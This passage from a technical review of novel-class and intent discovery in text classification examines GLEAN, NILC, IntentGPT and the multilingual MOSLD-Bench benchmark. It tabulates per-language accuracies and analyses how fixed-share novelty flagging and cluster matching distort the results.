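GLEAN still depends on reasonable initial clusters. With 5% of classes known, accuracy was 88% on CLINC150 but only 31% on BANKING77 and 22% on StackOverflow, where 5% of the 20 topics is a single class. Like most of these tests, the main results assume the number of classes is known. Replacing k-means with HDBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters itself, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on CLINC150 and BANKING77.

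#### When a name hides a mixed cluster

A language model will give almost any group of texts a plausible name. In an example from Zou and colleagues, the model named a cluster of questions about adding money to an account "top_up_by_card", but only two of the five sample questions belonged to that intent. The other three were about which cards and currencies the bank supports. The description also mentioned American Express, which appeared in only one question.

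With ten sample texts per cluster, the generated names covered 77% of the true categories. An uncertain text from one of the missing categories can't get the right description, because no cluster has it. Signs of this problem include two clusters with almost the same name, or a name that repeats a detail from a single text. Reading texts from the edge of the cluster as well as the centre is a better check, since the model generated the name from central texts only.

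*IntentGPT* (2024) uses a language model to name intents as texts arrive. The model could give the same intent several names, such as "lost card", "missing card" and "card not found", so the prompt includes names from earlier texts and encourages the model to reuse them.

NILC uses names to assign texts to clusters. A language model summarises ten texts from each cluster in one sentence, and the embedding of this sentence becomes the cluster's second centre. The model also rewrites the ten most ambiguous texts. For example, it turns "Confusion regarding laziness" into a question about laziness in functional programming languages. NILC keeps the new version only if it fits the clusters better than the original.

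That test is weaker than it sounds because the model is prompted to choose a cluster and rewrite the text as a perfect example of it. The new version should fit that cluster well even if the model chose the wrong one.

With some labelled texts and the number of intents given, NILC's accuracy was 91.9% on CLINC150 and 81.1% on BANKING77, 1.7 and 2.6 points above the best earlier method. Without labels, it raised accuracy on StackOverflow from 69.2% to 76.6%. But removing either the summaries or the rewriting lowered the result by less than 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues didn't test removing both at once, so it's unclear whether either one is nearly enough alone or most of the gain comes from another part of the method.

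### MOSLD-Bench

Most discovery tests give the system all the texts at once. MOSLD-Bench, on which Costache and colleagues tested the frozen BERT models described earlier, instead introduces new classes in three stages. It has 960,438 texts in 12 languages, mostly news articles. The texts for seven of the languages come at least partly from existing datasets. For the other five, the researchers collected articles from local news sites and used the sites' sections as labels.

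In each language, two or three new classes join the four known ones in the first test, and each later test adds two to four more, for a total of 10 to 14. At each stage, the system processes the test texts as follows:

1. Compute the energy score of every text and flag the 15% with the highest energy as novel.
2. Group the flagged texts with k-means, choosing the k between 2 and 8 with the highest silhouette coefficient.
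3. Find the ten most distinctive words in each cluster, and use BERT's embedding of this list as the cluster's centre.
4. Keep the 40% of each cluster's texts closest to this centre, add the clusters to the list of classes and retrain.

Keeping only the most typical texts should leave out many that ended up in the wrong cluster. But it can also teach the classifier a narrow version of the class, and if the keywords are poor, it keeps the wrong texts. Costache and colleagues tested two versions. V1 retrains with ordinary cross-entropy, and V2 adds a contrastive loss that pulls texts towards their cluster's centre. Neither was consistently better. These are the accuracies for V1.

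| Language | Known, test 1 | Known, test 3 | New, test 1 | New, test 2 | New, test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 95.9% | 95.2% | 84.5% | 52.3% | 25.4% |
| Bengali | 80.5% | 79.7% | 34.6% | 28.1% | 17.8% |
| Chinese | 95.7% | 94.4% | 57.2% | 54.8% | 35.9% |
| English | 93.1% | 90.9% | 45.5% | 25.3% | 23.9% |
| French | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.9% | 47.6% | 29.3% |
| Hungarian | 94.7% | 93.1% | 38.8% | 51.0% | 22.8% |
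| Italian | 88.2% | 81.2% | 42.6% | 29.8% | 23.6% |
| Japanese | 90.2% | 78.1% | 7.5% | 40.6% | 32.5% |
| Romanian | 94.8% | 94.4% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Russian | 88.8% | 82.0% | 35.3% | 36.3% | 23.2% |
| Spanish | 93.2% | 92.8% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| Turkish | 77.8% | 72.2% | 10.2% | 4.3% | 2.5% |

Accuracy on known classes mostly stayed high, though it fell by 12 points in Japanese. In nine of the 12 languages, accuracy on new classes was lower in the third test than in the first. The figures for new classes appear to cover every class added after the original training, because overall accuracy calculated on that assumption matches the published figure in most cases.

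Three of the table's accuracies on new classes don't match the overall accuracies. In the third test, the overall accuracy implies about 36% on new classes for Arabic instead of 25.4%, and about 29% for Hungarian instead of 22.8%. In the first test, it implies about 2% for Turkish instead of 10.2%. The decline for Arabic is therefore probably less steep than the table shows, though still large, and there may have been no decline for Turkish.

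In most languages, discovery was better than freezing the classifier. In the first Arabic test, V1 labelled 90.6% of all texts correctly and the frozen classifier 51.7%. In Turkish, however, the frozen classifier had the higher overall accuracy in all three tests, because V1 recognised too few texts from new classes to make up for its added errors on known ones.

#### The near-zero scores

The way Costache and colleagues match clusters to classes may explain some of the lowest scores. They use the Hungarian algorithm, but they compare each cluster's keywords with the class names instead of counting the texts that the cluster and class share. This inflates scores less than the usual method, because the labels of individual texts don't influence the match. But a cluster made up almost entirely of health articles would score close to zero if its keywords happened to resemble "culture".

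In the first Romanian test, 0.2% of the new texts is about nine articles, although the system flagged nearly 1,300 texts. Either the retrained classifier almost never used its new classes for the right texts, or the matching gave the clusters the wrong names. Recomputing the score with matches based on counts would show which explanation is correct.

#### GPT-4o on French and Turkish

Costache and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the texts from the first test in two languages. They told it the four known classes, asked it to name any new ones, and then asked it to classify each text. The model's high price limited the size of the test. The table gives overall accuracy.

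| Language | Frozen classifier | V1 | V2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 34.0% | 88.9% | 86.2% | 71.3% |
| Turkish | 51.8% | 50.7% | 51.2% | 45.4% |

In the first Turkish test, which includes only seven of the original dataset's 13 classes, GPT-4o proposed nearly all 13 labels. Costache and colleagues suspect that it learned them in pre-training. But newspapers divide their coverage into similar sections, so a model could also produce many of the labels without having been trained on the dataset. The extra labels would have lowered its score, because any text it assigned to an absent class counted as an error.

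### How detection errors reach the retrained classifier

One cause of the low scores is that the first step always flags 15% of the texts as new. Costache and colleagues themselves note in their survey that the share of texts from unknown classes can't be estimated in advance. The first English test has 21,000 texts in seven equal classes, three of them new, so 9,000 texts (43%) are new. The system flags only 3,150 texts, so even if every flag were right, it would find only 35% of the new ones.

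Some flags will be wrong. Suppose 80% are right.

| | Known classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the test | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| Flagged as novel | 630 | 2,520 |
| Given a known label | 11,370 | 6,480 |

More than a third of the texts now labeled with a known class actually belong to a new one. Adding these texts to the training data for the known classes would teach the classifier to treat the new classes as part of the known ones. The published description mentions adding only texts from the clusters, which avoids this problem, but then the classifier learns nothing from the 6,480 missed texts.

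The wrongly flagged texts reach the training data. Suppose the 2,520 correct flags consist of 1,500 texts from one new class, 900 from another and 120 from a third, which closely resembles a known class. K-means might put each of the first two classes in its own cluster and group the 120 texts with the 630 wrongly flagged texts from known classes.

That third cluster has 750 texts, and the system keeps 300 of them for retraining. If the mixture stays the same, 252 of these are from known classes and 48 are from the new one. The retrained classifier then has a "new" class that mostly duplicates an old one, and it starts assigning the old class's texts to the new class. In the actual test, accuracy on known classes fell from 99.8% with the frozen classifier to 93.1%, with about 800 more texts misclassified.

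As in NoveltyTask, texts from new classes that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class stay out of the training data. The next stage may miss similar texts again because their energy can be low.

The 15% limit applies only to the first pass, and the retrained classifier can recognise texts that the detector missed. In the English test, the retrained classifier labelled 45.5% of the new texts correctly, although the first pass could have flagged only 35%. In Arabic, it labelled 84.5% correctly, although the first pass could have flagged at most about 31%. A few good examples of each new class can therefore be enough to learn it, and the limit matters most when it leaves a class with hardly any examples.

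The limit also doesn't explain by itself why accuracy fell at later stages. In the second English test, 30% of the texts belong to newly added classes, and the system could flag up to half of those. But texts from earlier classes that it failed to learn also have high energy, so it may flag them instead. If it had learned only one of the first three new classes, half of the 30,000 texts would be from classes it didn't know, and it could flag at most 30% of these.

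Flagging a fixed share of texts causes the opposite problem when new texts are rare. If 5% of the texts are new and the system flags 15%, at least two thirds of the flagged texts are from known classes, and most clusters will also come from known classes.

Setting the threshold on held-out texts from known classes avoids both problems, because the number of texts flagged then depends on how many look unfamiliar. A detector that flags 5% of texts from known classes and 60% of those from new classes would flag 6,000 texts in the first English test, 5,400 of them correctly.

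Reading a few texts from each cluster before retraining would catch many of the remaining errors. With at most eight clusters per stage, a random sample of 20 texts from each comes to at most 160 texts, instead of 3,150. In the mixed cluster above, about 17 of the 20 would come from a known class, and the team could discard the cluster or merge it with that class.
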